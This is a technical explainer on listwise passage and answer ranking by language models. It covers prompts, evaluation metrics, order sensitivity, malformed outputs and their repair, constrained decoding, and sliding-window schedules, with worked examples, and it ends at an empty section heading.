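# Listwise ranking by language models and its limits

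## What listwise ranking is and how a ranking is scored

In listwise ranking, a large language model reads all the items, or a sizeable batch of them, in one prompt and returns them in order, usually from best to worst. Other methods show the model one or two items at a time and assemble the order afterwards. Researchers began using listwise ranking in 2023 to improve the order of search results. They have since applied it to book and film recommendation and to judging the answers that language models write.

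Listwise ranking is typically used in search, where running a language model over a whole collection would take too much computation. One common test set holds 8.8 million passages. A faster method therefore selects a smaller set of passages, called the candidates. This method is often BM25, a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 returns, say, 100 candidates in a rough order, called the initial order, and the language model then reorders them to put the most useful ones first. The language model cannot recover a passage that BM25 missed, so the first selection limits how good the final ranking can be.

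In the other case, a language model acts as a judge and ranks several answers to the same prompt by quality. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one that the judge placed highest. Developers can also turn such a ranking into a reward during training. Answers are harder to rank than passages because answers from the same model tend to be very similar, and no earlier method has sorted them into an informative initial order.

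### Three ways to judge the same candidates

Suppose the query is "how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk". Passage A gives the time for a firm yolk. Passage B gives a range of boiling times but doesn't mention yolks. Passage C is a history of the egg cup. BM25 returns them in the order C, A, B.

Pointwise scoring takes three calls to the model. Each prompt contains the query, a single passage and a true-or-false question about whether the passage is relevant. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". If A gets 0.94, B 0.61 and C 0.07, sorting the scores gives A, B, C. A and B never appear in the same prompt. In a variant, the model writes a grade instead, for instance from 1 to 10.

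In pairwise comparison, the model is shown two passages at a time and asked which one serves the query better. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, ask about each pair twice, once in each order, so the three pairs in the example take six calls. A passage earns one point for every opponent it beats in both calls, and half a point for every pair on which the two calls disagree. If A beats both rivals and B beats C, the totals are 2, 1 and 0, and the ranking is again A, B, C. If the two calls on B and C had disagreed, each passage would have earned half a point. Qin and colleagues break ties by the initial order, so C would have ranked ahead of B.

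A listwise call gives the model all three passages at once, numbered in the order they arrive, so C is [1], A is [2] and B is [3]. The model writes "[2] > [3] > [1]", which means A, B, C. The answer has no scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the passages are. Some listwise calls return a different output, for example the top few candidates or a score for each one, but the model still reads the candidates together before judging any of them.

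With 100 candidates, pointwise scoring takes 100 model calls, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 9,900. Listwise ranking takes one call if all the candidates fit in the prompt. In 2023 they usually didn't, so researchers ranked long lists in overlapping batches, a procedure known as the sliding window.

"Listwise" also has an older meaning in search research, where it describes training a ranker on whole lists of documents. A ranker trained this way can still score each document separately when in use, which makes it pointwise by the definitions above.

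### Origins in 2023

Two groups published the method in the spring of 2023. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*, tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and their version became known as RankGPT. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Listwise Document Reranking with a Large Language Model*, tested their version, LRL, on GPT-3, having done the work in late 2022. Both methods were zero-shot, meaning the researchers gave the language model instructions but did not train it to rank.

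One practical attraction of listwise ranking was that its output, an ordering such as "[2] > [3] > [1]", is plain text, which any model interface can return. Earlier zero-shot methods needed the probabilities a model assigns to words. One scored a passage by the probability of the user's query as a question about that passage. Another used the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the passage was relevant. GPT-4's interface returned text without probabilities, so neither method could run on what was then the strongest model.

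A developer could have asked GPT-4 for a written grade for each passage instead, but with 100 passages on a ten-step scale, many would tie, and the grades would not determine their order. Grades from separate calls also have to be calibrated, so that a 7 means the same quality for every passage. Qin and colleagues point out that calibration is hard to achieve across prompts and that ranking does not need it, because ranking depends only on which candidate is better.

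Relying on text makes it harder to recover from an unusable listwise answer. If the answer to a pointwise question is unusable, a program can still look up the probability of "Yes", where the interface provides it. It can't do the same for an ordering, because 20 candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, far too many to look up the probability of each. Some interfaces still return only text, and Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Emptiness* that their own method for correcting rankings cannot run on them.

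### Scoring a ranking against known relevance

Researchers score a ranking against relevance judgments, usually from human annotators who grade each passage for each query. The usual measure in search is nDCG@k, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top k places. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

Each candidate's credit is its relevance grade divided by log₂(place + 1), so a relevant passage counts for less the lower it is ranked. For example, annotators might give A a 2, B a 1 and C a 0, and a ranker might return A, C, B.

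| Place | Candidate | Relevance | Divisor | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | C | 0 | log₂ 3 = 1.585 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | log₂ 4 = 2 | 0.5 |

The credits add up to 2.5. The ideal order, A, B, C, would score 2 + 1/1.585 = 2.631. Dividing 2.5 by 2.631 gives an nDCG@3 of 0.95.

That score seems high for a ranking that placed a history of the egg cup above a passage on boiling times. Even the fully reversed order, C, B, A, gets 0.62, because in a list of three the relevant passages always count towards the score. With 100 candidates and a cut-off at ten, a bad ranker can place every relevant passage below the cut-off and score 0. An nDCG value therefore means little without the list length and cut-off, and is best compared with the score of the initial order on the same data. Two formulas are also in use. The one above uses the grade itself as the gain, while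 the other uses 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which gives top grades more weight and would give the first ranking 0.96.

Answers to a prompt often lack relevance grades, and researchers may know only which answer is best. Wang and colleagues used a benchmark with four answers per prompt and counted how often the judge picked the best one.

### What seeing the candidates together should add

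Researchers hope that ranking candidates in one call will hold them all to the same standard. Unlike a pointwise judge, which sees each candidate separately, a listwise judge can compare similar passages directly. Ma and colleagues stated this hope as a hypothesis. After seeing their results, Sun and colleagues suggested two mechanisms: direct comparison brings out small differences, and reading several passages helps the model understand the query more fully, since one passage may supply what another leaves out. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for reinforcement learning, similarly expresses the hope that ranking answers together will separate them more sharply.

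In the cleanest early test, Ma and colleagues gave the same GPT-3 model the same 100 BM25 passages per query and changed only the format. Switching to the listwise format raised nDCG@10 from 0.598 to 0.658, from 0.609 to 0.622 and from 0.568 to 0.600 on three yearly editions of the TREC Deep Learning track, a web-search benchmark. Ma and colleagues concede that the model may have seen some of the test data in training, but that would have helped both formats. The gains are real but uneven, and the first two editions have only 43 and 54 queries.

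Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 75.6 on the 0-to-100 scale on the first of those editions, against 71.8 for monoT5, a ranker of 3 billion parameters trained on human relevance labels. To rule out memorised answers, they also built a test of 21 questions about events after GPT-4's release, on which GPT-4 scored 90.5 and monoT5 scored 84.6. These results show that a strong model can produce excellent rankings from a listwise prompt. They don't show how much the prompt contributed, because GPT-4 was also a far larger model than monoT5.

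Wang and colleagues tested listwise, pairwise and pointwise judging on 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters. On average, the models picked the best of four answers 21.0% of the time with listwise judging, 19.7% with pairwise and 17.3% with pointwise. All three results were below the 25% expected from random guessing, so judging the answers by a shared standard was of little use to these models.

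### The same set in any order

A set of candidates has no order of its own. If BM25 had delivered the egg passages as B, A, C, the right ranking would still be A, B, C. Lv and colleagues accordingly treat permutation invariance as a requirement for an ideal ranker: the same candidates should give the same ranking whatever order they arrive in. For rankers that produce scores, Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, write the requirement as an equation. If C is the candidate set, H the shared context (for instance the query), and π any shuffle, then

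s_π(i)(H, π(C)) = s_i(H, C).

In words, every candidate keeps its score when the list is shuffled. If the scores stay with the candidates, so does the ranking.

Pointwise scoring meets the requirement automatically, except for ties, because each call contains only one candidate. Comparing every pair in both orders comes close to meeting it, again except for ties. A listwise call is not guaranteed to meet it, because of how language models process their input.

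Most current language models process text from left to right, handling each word using only the text up to that point. The order of the passages therefore changes the model's computation, even when their text stays the same. If the passages arrive as C, A, B, the model represents C before seeing A or B, and represents B after seeing both C and A. If they arrive as B, A, C, it represents B before seeing either of the others.

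Bito and colleagues identify this as one of two sources of order dependence. The other is how a model tracks position. In many models, one word's influence on another depends partly on how many words lie between them, and a shuffle changes each candidate's distance from the instructions and the query. Numbering can add to the effect, because if [1] always goes to the first passage, a shuffle changes a passage's label as well as its place. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, avoided this by giving each item a fixed letter before shuffling, and also turned off random sampling so that the same prompt would always give the same output. The rankings still varied with the order.

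A model might learn to give the same ranking for most shuffles of its input, but its design does not guarantee this. How much this dependence on order matters is debatable. *ResRank* (2026), which describes a listwise ranker for search, argues that the problem is smaller in practice because first-stage methods already return lists in rough order of relevance. This is a fair point about search with a decent first stage. It does not hold where the first stage is poor, and it does not apply to sampled answers, which come in no meaningful order.

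Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, so it can measure this kind of stability. It is the number of candidate pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose one input order yields the ranking A, B, C, D, E and another yields C, A, B, D, E. Two of the ten pairs, or one in five, changed order (C with A and C with B), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

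Tau gives every position equal weight. Moving E up to third, which gives A, B, E, C, D, also reverses two pairs and scores 0.6, even though the top two have not moved. A user who reads only the first result would notice the earlier change but not this one.

Tau also requires no relevance judgments, which makes it easy to compute but easy to overinterpret. A program that ignored the query and sorted passages alphabetically would score a perfect 1 across every shuffle. nDCG measures how good one observed ranking is, but not whether a different input order would have changed it. Bito and colleagues therefore report both, averaging over several shuffles of each candidate set.

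## Writing the prompt and reading the ranking back

A listwise call can fail to produce a usable ranking. The model needs a way to refer to each candidate, and a program has to turn the model's text into an ordering of the passages. The program also needs a rule for handling text that leaves out a candidate or names one twice.

### The RankGPT prompt

Sun and colleagues published their full RankGPT prompt in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?*. *RankLLM* (Sharifymoghaddam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package of the same name for ranking with language models. The package still uses the RankGPT prompt by default.

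The version for chat models opens by telling the model that it is RankGPT, an assistant that ranks passages by relevance. The next message gives the number of passages and the query, and explains that each passage has a number in square brackets. The passages follow one per message, starting with [1]. A short acknowledgement in the model's name follows each passage. The researchers wrote these in advance, so the whole exchange reaches the model as a single request.

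The last message repeats the query and asks for the passages in descending order of relevance. It gives the output format, with "[1] > [2]" as an example, and tells the model to write only the ranking. If the model outputs "[2] > [3] > [1]", the program looks up which passage had each number.

Sun and colleagues don't explain why the query appears twice, but the repetition suits a model that processes text from left to right. The first copy lets the model use the query as it processes each passage. The second comes after as many as 20 passages, close to where the model begins to write.

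*VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) tested the parts of a listwise prompt separately, though with pictures instead of text. The model, Qwen3.6-27B, was given a photograph of a person and ordered up to six others by how likely they were to show the same person. Adding a sentence that said which image was the query and which were candidates put a correct match in first place for an extra 4.8 to 8.5% of queries. Removing parts of the task description lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points, and none of those losses was statistically significant. The benchmark covers only 22 people, and a query photograph is easier to mistake for a candidate than a typed question is. The same confusion could arise in text when the query is a document.

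### Identifiers, scores and reasoning

Numbers work well as identifiers when a program reads the ordering as text. They cause problems for methods that look up the probability of a single token, the unit in which a model reads and writes, because many models split a number such as 12 into two tokens. In *FIRST*, Gangi Reddy, Doo and colleagues (2024) therefore label the candidates with letters, which allow 26 candidates per call instead of nine.

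Some developers ask for JSON, a text format with named fields, instead of a plain ordering. In *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), three models ranked eight documents per call and returned the indices as JSON, and the program never had to fall back on a substitute ranking. But JSON adds ways to fail. In the experiments for *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a strict grading program rejected 97 files of ranked experiments because the models had renamed or rearranged the fields. In 31 of them, the list had a name such as "item_ids" instead of "order". A simple script recovered the orderings without changing any experiment's place.

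A JSON answer can also include a score for each candidate, which a plain ordering lacks. But scores can tie, and if the model skips a candidate, the program has no score to sort it by.

The RankGPT prompt forbids any explanation, and Dominguez-Dager and colleagues switched off their model's reasoning mode. Reasoning first would let a model compare the candidates before ranking them, but it makes the output longer and harder to read back. A sentence such as "[3] answers the query better than [1]" contains two identifiers, and a program that collects every number in brackets would take them as the start of the ranking. If a prompt allows reasoning, the output therefore needs a clear marker for where the final ranking begins.

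### How outputs go wrong

A valid ordering of 20 candidates contains each of the 20 identifiers exactly once. A model can get this wrong by omitting, repeating or inventing an identifier. It can also refuse to rank, or surround the ordering with text that the program can't separate from it.

In 2023, Sun and colleagues counted several of these faults over 97 queries. The oldest model, text-davinci-003, left out 280 identifiers, gpt-3.5-turbo left out 153 and GPT-4 left out one. Only gpt-3.5-turbo repeated identifiers, 14 times. GPT-4 refused most often, 11 times, against 7 for gpt-3.5-turbo and none for text-davinci-003. In a typical refusal, the model answered that none of the passages was directly relevant to the query.

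Each query took about ten calls, so GPT-4 refused roughly 1% of calls. The omission rate is less clear, because Sun and colleagues describe the figure once as a count of missing identifiers and once as a count of incomplete outputs. For text-davinci-003, it could mean that about 1.4% of identifiers were missing or that 29% of outputs were incomplete.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues made a similar count with newer models. Each model ranked 100 BM25 candidates per query, in batches of 20, on five editions of the TREC Deep Learning track. RankVicuna and RankZephyr are open models trained on rankings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and LiT5-Distill is a smaller model trained to rank. The other four are general-purpose models. GPT-4o-mini appears three times, once each with the RankGPT prompt, Ma and colleagues' LRL prompt, and APEER, a variant of the RankGPT prompt.

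| Ranker | Missing (%) | Repeated (%) | Wrong format (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankVicuna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| RankZephyr | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| LiT5-Distill | 9.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 96.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, RankGPT prompt | 28.2 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 63.4 |
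| GPT-4o-mini, LRL prompt | 28.8 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, APEER prompt | 75.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 22.8 |

Training on rankings nearly eliminated malformed output in two of the three specialised models. The rate of malformed output varied widely among the general-purpose models, and for GPT-4o-mini it also depended on the wording of the prompt. These figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

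Each row adds up to 100, which suggests that each response was counted under only one fault. For Qwen 2.5, the table lists 26.4% of responses as repeating a candidate and none as missing one. But if a model writes 20 identifiers for 20 candidates and repeats one, it must leave out another. Qwen 2.5 may therefore have left out candidates despite the zero under "Missing".

Longer lists also make failures more common. In one of their four test scenarios, Dominguez-Dager and colleagues corrected Qwen3.6-27B's output for 0.2% of queries with ten or fewer candidates and for 32.0% with 40. Failure rates also depend on the model. With at most six candidates, the first answer from the related Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was invalid 8.55% of the time, against 0.35% for Qwen3.6-27B. The eight-document test in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* fits the pattern for list length, because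 two of its models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, sometimes failed on batches of 20. But that test also used a different prompt, so the shorter list may not be the only reason for the difference. Most of the models in these newer counts are small, and the strongest models of 2026 may fail less often.

Invented identifiers are easy to catch when the candidates are numbered, since [27] can't belong to a list of 20, but harder to spot when the task uses the candidates' real names. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports a gene-ranking test in which one setup produced 20 gene identifiers per run that were absent from the input table, while two others produced none. The invented identifiers looked real and recurred across runs, so checking for agreement between runs would not have exposed them. Comparing each identifier with the input list did.

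### Repairing an ordering

RankLLM repairs a malformed output in three steps. It strips any surrounding text, keeps only the first occurrence of each identifier, and adds the missing identifiers at the end in their original order. Suppose five candidates arrive as [1] to [5] and the model writes:

"Here is the ranking: [4] > [2] > [4] > [5] > [1]"

1. Removing the introduction leaves 4, 2, 4, 5, 1.
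2. Dropping the second 4 leaves 4, 2, 5, 1.
3. Candidate 3 is missing, so it goes to the end: 4, 2, 5, 1, 3.

The result is a valid ordering, but the repair, not the model, placed candidate 3 last. The second [4] may have been an error for [3], in which case the ranking should be 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. If candidate 3 is the most relevant passage, ranking it last instead of first cuts its nDCG credit from 1 to 0.39 per unit of relevance. When the ranking serves as a training reward, the same repair penalises an answer only because the judge omitted it.

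The more passages the model omits, the more the initial order determines the result. If the model stops after "[4] > [2]", the repaired ranking is 4, 2, 1, 3, 5, with the last three passages in BM25 order. If the model refuses to rank, the repair returns BM25's ranking unchanged. Both results look like ordinary rankings, and they may score reasonably well because BM25's order is usually reasonable.

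Sun and colleagues, who used the same rule for missing passages, may have reported an extreme case. ChatGLM-6B, a small open model, scored 54.26, 52.77 and 50.58 on nDCG at cut-offs of 1, 5 and 10, while BM25 alone scored 54.26, 52.78 and 50.58. The model may have copied the input order, or it may have written unusable answers that the repair replaced with the input order. Either could produce these scores, so checking which happened would require the raw outputs.

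Two prompts can produce nearly the same ranking score even when one leads to far more invalid outputs. On the 2019 edition of the TREC track, GPT-4o-mini reached an nDCG@10 of 0.7338 with the RankGPT prompt and 0.7335 with the APEER prompt. Yet across the five editions, 63.4% of its outputs were valid with RankGPT and 22.8% with APEER, so more than three-quarters of the APEER outputs needed repair. One likely reason the scores were so close is that nDCG@10 counts only the top ten places, so omitting poor candidates has little effect on it.

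Failure rates therefore need to be logged along with the ranking. RankLLM can store the prompt and raw response for every call, and its ResponseAnalyzer tool sorts the responses into the four categories in the table above. Recording how many places the repair filled also helps, because a response that omits one candidate and one that omits fifteen both count as one "missing" response.

Another option is to ask the model again. Dominguez-Dager and colleagues sent a correction prompt up to twice before falling back on the ranking from one of their image-matching systems. In their six-candidate test, the correction prompt repaired 6.79% of responses from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and another 1.76% remained invalid. Asking again lets the model place the missing candidate itself, but it requires extra calls and may still end in the fallback ranking.

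### Ruling out invalid orderings

Pairwise comparison avoids most of these faults by asking for one winner at a time. A listwise method can also prevent them if the developer has access to more than the model's finished text.

As the model writes, constrained decoding allows it to choose only identifiers it has not yet used. After [4] and [2], the model can write only [1], [3] or [5], so the finished ordering must contain each candidate once. This requires control over the probabilities of the model's next token, which a developer has when running an open model but not through an interface that returns only text. A constraint that requires only a JSON list of whole numbers would still accept 4, 2, 4, 5, 1.

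The constraint also hides cases where the model would have answered that no passage is relevant. The model has to produce an ordering instead, and no error appears in the log.

In *DiffuRank*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a constraint on LLaDA-1.5, a diffusion language model that they had trained to rank. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made up of blanks and fills in several at a time, rather than writing from left to right, so two blanks can easily receive the same identifier. Without a constraint, only about 17% of the orderings were valid. Liu and colleagues then had the program consider every pairing of a blank with an unused identifier, from most to least probable, and skip any pairing whose blank or identifier was already taken. All the orderings became valid, and nDCG@10 rose from 69.22 to 72.92 on the 2019 edition of the TREC track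 and from 65.07 to 71.72 on the 2020 edition. The lower scores were calculated after the malformed orderings had been repaired, so relying on repair can reduce nDCG@10 by far more than the GPT-4o-mini scores suggest.

FIRST, the method of Gangi Reddy and colleagues, ranks candidates without generating an ordering. When a model is about to write the first identifier, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. FIRST sorts the candidates by the logits of their letters. If A has 2.1, B has 4.0 and C has −0.3, the ranking is B, A, C. Every candidate has exactly one logit, so none can be missing or repeated.

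These logits are meant to predict only which candidate comes first. Gangi Reddy and colleagues found that in RankZephyr they also agreed fairly well with the rest of the ranking that the model went on to write, and much better than in a model without ranking training. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make the logits more useful, adding a penalty for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If candidate i should rank above candidate j, the penalty is

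log(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)) / (r_i + r_j),

where s is a candidate's logit and r is its correct rank. (The published formula has the two logits the other way round, which would reward reversed rankings and is presumably a misprint.) The divisor gives mistakes near the top more weight. It is 3 for the candidates that belong in first and second place and 39 for those in nineteenth and twentieth, so the same mistake counts 13 times as much at the top.

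Across 11 datasets from BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks from different fields, FIRST averaged an nDCG@10 of 54.3. The same base model averaged 52.3 when Gangi Reddy and colleagues trained it in the usual way and had it write out the full ordering. The two models differ in both their training and how the ranking is read, so the gain can't be credited to the logits alone. FIRST also halved the time per ranking. It saves only the time spent writing identifiers, because the model still has to read the passages.

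FIRST needs single-token identifiers, access to the logits and, for good results, additional training. It also loses much of its speed if the model reasons before ranking, because the model must write out its reasoning before the first identifier.

Liu and colleagues' other method treats ranking as an assignment problem, in which each place must receive exactly one candidate. In a single pass, the diffusion model gives a probability for every candidate in every place. For three candidates, X, Y and Z, the probabilities might be:

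| Place | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Taking the most probable candidate for each place gives X, X, Z, which repeats X and omits Y. RankLLM's repair rule would turn this into X, Z, Y. The assignment method scores each complete ordering by multiplying the probabilities of its three placements. X, Z, Y gets 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.03, while Y, X, Z gets 0.45 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.189, the highest of the six possible orderings. The repair rule puts Y last because it doesn't use Y's 0.45 probability of being first.

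With 20 candidates, there are far too many orderings to check one by one. Liu and colleagues take the negative logarithm of each candidate's probability of being in each place, then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the ordering with the lowest total. That ordering also has the highest product of probabilities.

After training, the assignment method averaged 55.21 on eight BEIR datasets. Liu and colleagues trained two conventional models on the same data, and when these wrote out their orderings, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.28 and Qwen3-8B averaged 53.39. Without ranking training, the assignment method averaged 49.30, lower than Qwen3-8B's 50.91.

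The method needs the probabilities for all places at once. A left-to-right model doesn't supply them directly, because its probabilities for second place depend on the identifier it has already put first. Even a diffusion model, when limited to a single pass, can't reconsider one place after the others are filled. The constrained version allows some revision over several passes, but its average was almost the same, at 55.10.

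## Ranking a long list in several calls

When researchers began using listwise ranking, one call could hold about 20 passages, while the first-stage search usually returned 100. A program had to split the list into batches and combine the results, which is harder with orderings than with scores. If one call returns A > B and another returns C > D, the two orderings don't determine whether A ranks above C. To compare across batches, the program has to put passages from different batches into the same call. Several schedules do this, and they differ in how many calls they need, how many can run at once, and how much a bad initial order harms the result.

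### The sliding window

The first listwise rankers, RankGPT and LRL, both used a sliding window. The window size w is the number of candidates in each call, and the step s is the number of places the window moves between calls. The program starts with M candidates in their initial order.

1. It asks the model to rank the last w candidates and writes them back in their new order.
2. It moves the window s places up the list and asks the model to rank the w candidates now inside it.
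3. It repeats the second step until the window reaches the top.

Neighbouring windows overlap by w − s places. Each call therefore passes its best w − s candidates to the next call, which ranks them with s new ones. The rest keep the positions they had after the earlier call.

The window moves upwards so that good passages the first-stage search ranked too low can reach the top. In one upward pass, a candidate can rise from the bottom of the list to the top, but it can fall by at most w − 1 places. A downward pass would do the opposite. *Top-Down Partitioning for Efficient List-Wise Ranking* (Parry, MacAvaney and Ganguly, 2024) points out that it would give highly ranked passages chances to fall instead of finding the relevant ones below them.

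Ranking M passages with a window of w passages and a step of s takes (M − w)/s + 1 calls, rounded up if necessary. RankGPT's standard settings are w = 20 and s = 10, so 100 passages take 80/10 + 1 = 9 calls. The cost table in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* lists 10 requests per query and doesn't explain the extra one. Parry and colleagues give the formula M/s − 1, which equals the first formula when w is twice s and so also gives 9. *ListT5* (2024), which presents a tournament-based ranker, also counts 9 calls for RankGPT.

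The nine windows contain 180 passages in total, because 80 of the 100 places fall inside two windows. At 2023 prices, Sun and colleagues paid about $0.04 per query for gpt-3.5-turbo and $0.60 for GPT-4. Each call depends on the result of the one before, so the calls can't run at the same time. Sun and colleagues estimated that a query with ten calls takes 11 seconds with gpt-3.5-turbo and 32 seconds with GPT-4.

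Parry and colleagues also criticize the schedule for repeatedly sending the same strong candidates back to the model as they move up the list. They add that it starts with the passages least likely to be relevant, so the program can't save calls by stopping early.

### What one pass guarantees

Suppose eight candidates, in their initial order, have true qualities 3, 5, 1, 7, 2, 4, 8 and 6, and the model ranks every window perfectly. With a window size of w = 4 and a step of s = 2, one pass takes three calls.

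| Call | Places ranked | Model receives | Model returns | Whole list afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 8 | 2, 4, 8, 6 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 3, 5, 1, 7, 8, 6, 4, 2 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 1, 7, 8, 6 | 8, 7, 6, 1 | 3, 5, 8, 7, 6, 1, 4, 2 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 3, 5, 8, 7 | 8, 7, 5, 3 | 8, 7, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 2 |

The first two places are right, but the third is wrong. Candidate 6 should be third, but it finished fifth because the second call ranked it behind 8 and 7, and only two candidates could move on. Candidate 3 finished fourth, ahead of 6 and 4, because it started at the top and was compared only with the three others in the last window.

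If the model ranks every window correctly, one pass always gets the top w − s places of the list right. After the first call, the top w − s places of the window hold the best w − s candidates seen so far. The next window contains those candidates and s new ones. Any candidate left behind ranks below those w − s, so it can't be among the best w − s of the larger set. The best w − s of the larger set are therefore all in the new window, and the model puts them at the top. The same argument applies to every later call, and the top places of the last window are also the top places of the list.

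The guarantee extends no further, because the third place in the example was wrong even though the model made no mistakes. With w = 20 and s = 10, the guarantee covers the top ten places, the same ten that nDCG@10 scores. A step of 5 would extend it to 15 places but would take 17 calls.

A second pass of three calls sorts the rest of the example, turning 8, 7, 5, 3, 6, 1, 4, 2 into 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. If the same eight candidates start in order from worst to best, two passes give 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1, 4, 3, and the list needs a third. When the step is half the window, each pass guarantees that another s places are correct, so fully sorting 100 candidates with RankGPT's settings could take nine passes, or 81 calls.

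### When the initial order is poor

Sun and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the initial order. For each of the 43 queries in the TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, they gave gpt-3.5-turbo the same 100 passages in three different orders.

| Order given to the ranker | nDCG@1 | nDCG@5 | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 82.17 | 71.15 | 65.80 |
| Random order | 26.36 | 25.32 | 25.17 |
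| Reversed BM25 order | 36.43 | 31.79 | 32.77 |
| BM25 without reranking | 54.26 | 52.78 | 50.58 |

When the passages started in random order, gpt-3.5-turbo's ranking scored only half as much as BM25's own list. The schedule can't be the only cause, because a faultless ranker would have put the same ten passages at the top in all three tests, leaving nDCG@10 unchanged. The model must also have misranked passages inside the windows.

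The schedule does make such mistakes more damaging. A good passage at the bottom of the list has to finish in the top half of its window eight times in a row to reach the last window. If it succeeds 90% of the time, and each call is independent of the others, its chance of getting there is 0.9⁸, or 43%. At 99% per call the chance is 92%, and at 80% it is 17%. A good passage that starts in the top ten doesn't need to be carried forward, because it first appears in the last window. BM25 puts many of the relevant passages near the top, so most of them need to be carried forward only a few times.

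Sun and colleagues measured the inconsistency between calls directly. The model ranks passages twice when they move from one window to the next, and the study compared the two rankings using rank-biased overlap, which measures agreement and gives more weight to the top places. On a scale where 100 means identical rankings, GPT-4 scored 82.08, gpt-3.5-turbo 81.49 and the older text-davinci-003 72.30. GPT-4 was hardly more consistent than gpt-3.5-turbo, although it produced much better rankings.

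Carry-over losses don't fully explain the scores, though. If each call carried a good passage forward 90% of the time, a good passage in a random place would reach the last window about 66% of the time. In the reversed list, where most good passages start near the bottom, that would fall to around 43%. The reversed order should therefore have scored lower than the random one, but it scored about eight points higher.

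*Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) suggests another cause. In its tests, listwise ranking also did very poorly on shuffled lists, and the model often returned the same sequence of positions for different shuffles. For example, it might put the third passage first and the twelfth second, whatever those passages contained. Applying a fixed sequence to a shuffled list just produces another random order. A reversed list is still sorted, so a fixed sequence might preserve some of BM25's information.

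It is unknown whether gpt-3.5-turbo behaved this way in the TREC test. It clearly used the passages' content in another of Sun and colleagues' tests, which had 21 questions about recent events. There it ranked 20 shuffled passages in a single call and scored 75.71, against 55.77 for BM25. But nearly a third of those passages were relevant, which may have made them easier to rank than a typical window from a shuffled list of 100.

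### Repeated passes and trapped passages

Another pass might raise good passages that the first pass ranked too low. Sun and colleagues ran gpt-3.5-turbo over the list again, starting each pass from the previous ranking. On the 2019 queries, nDCG@10 rose from 65.80 to 66.62 after two passes and 66.97 after three. Over the same passes, nDCG@1 fell from 82.17 to 78.29. A faultless ranker would have ordered the top ten correctly on the first pass, so neither score would have changed. The fall in nDCG@1 is small for a set of 43 queries, since a single query can shift the score by 2.3 points.

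*TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit. On both the 2019 and 2020 editions, nDCG@10 rose over the first three RankGPT passes and then stopped improving. The model probably repeats many of its mistakes, so further passes can't correct them.

A stronger model can correct some of these errors. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 rerank only the top 30 passages from gpt-3.5-turbo's list, nDCG@10 reached 73.64, compared with 75.59 when GPT-4 ranked all 100. This cost about $0.14 per query, less than a quarter of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. However, if gpt-3.5-turbo ranks a relevant passage below 30th, GPT-4 can't move it up.

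In *Rank-without-GPT*, Zhang, Hofstätter and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rank, ran it in windows over 100 candidates per query and plotted each relevant passage's starting position against its final position. The plot had a chain of dense squares along the diagonal because many relevant passages had moved up within their first window or the next one and then stopped. Zhang and colleagues describe these passages as "trapped" in their local block. The squares appeared at every grade of relevance, but not when a pointwise ranker was used.

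Some trapping would occur even with a faultless ranker. If a query has 30 relevant passages, only ten can move with the window at a time, and the others are left behind, as candidate 6 was in the example. This doesn't lower nDCG@10 as long as the best ten keep moving. Zhang and colleagues' plot doesn't separate these passages from ones that the model wrongly left behind. It does show that the window can move passages a long way, since the top 20 passages came from a wider range of starting places than the pointwise ranker's top 20 did.

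Trapping matters more when the lower places count, as in a training reward that uses every rank. It also makes a full ordering from one pass less reliable than its top ten, and the output doesn't show where the reliable part ends.

### Tournaments

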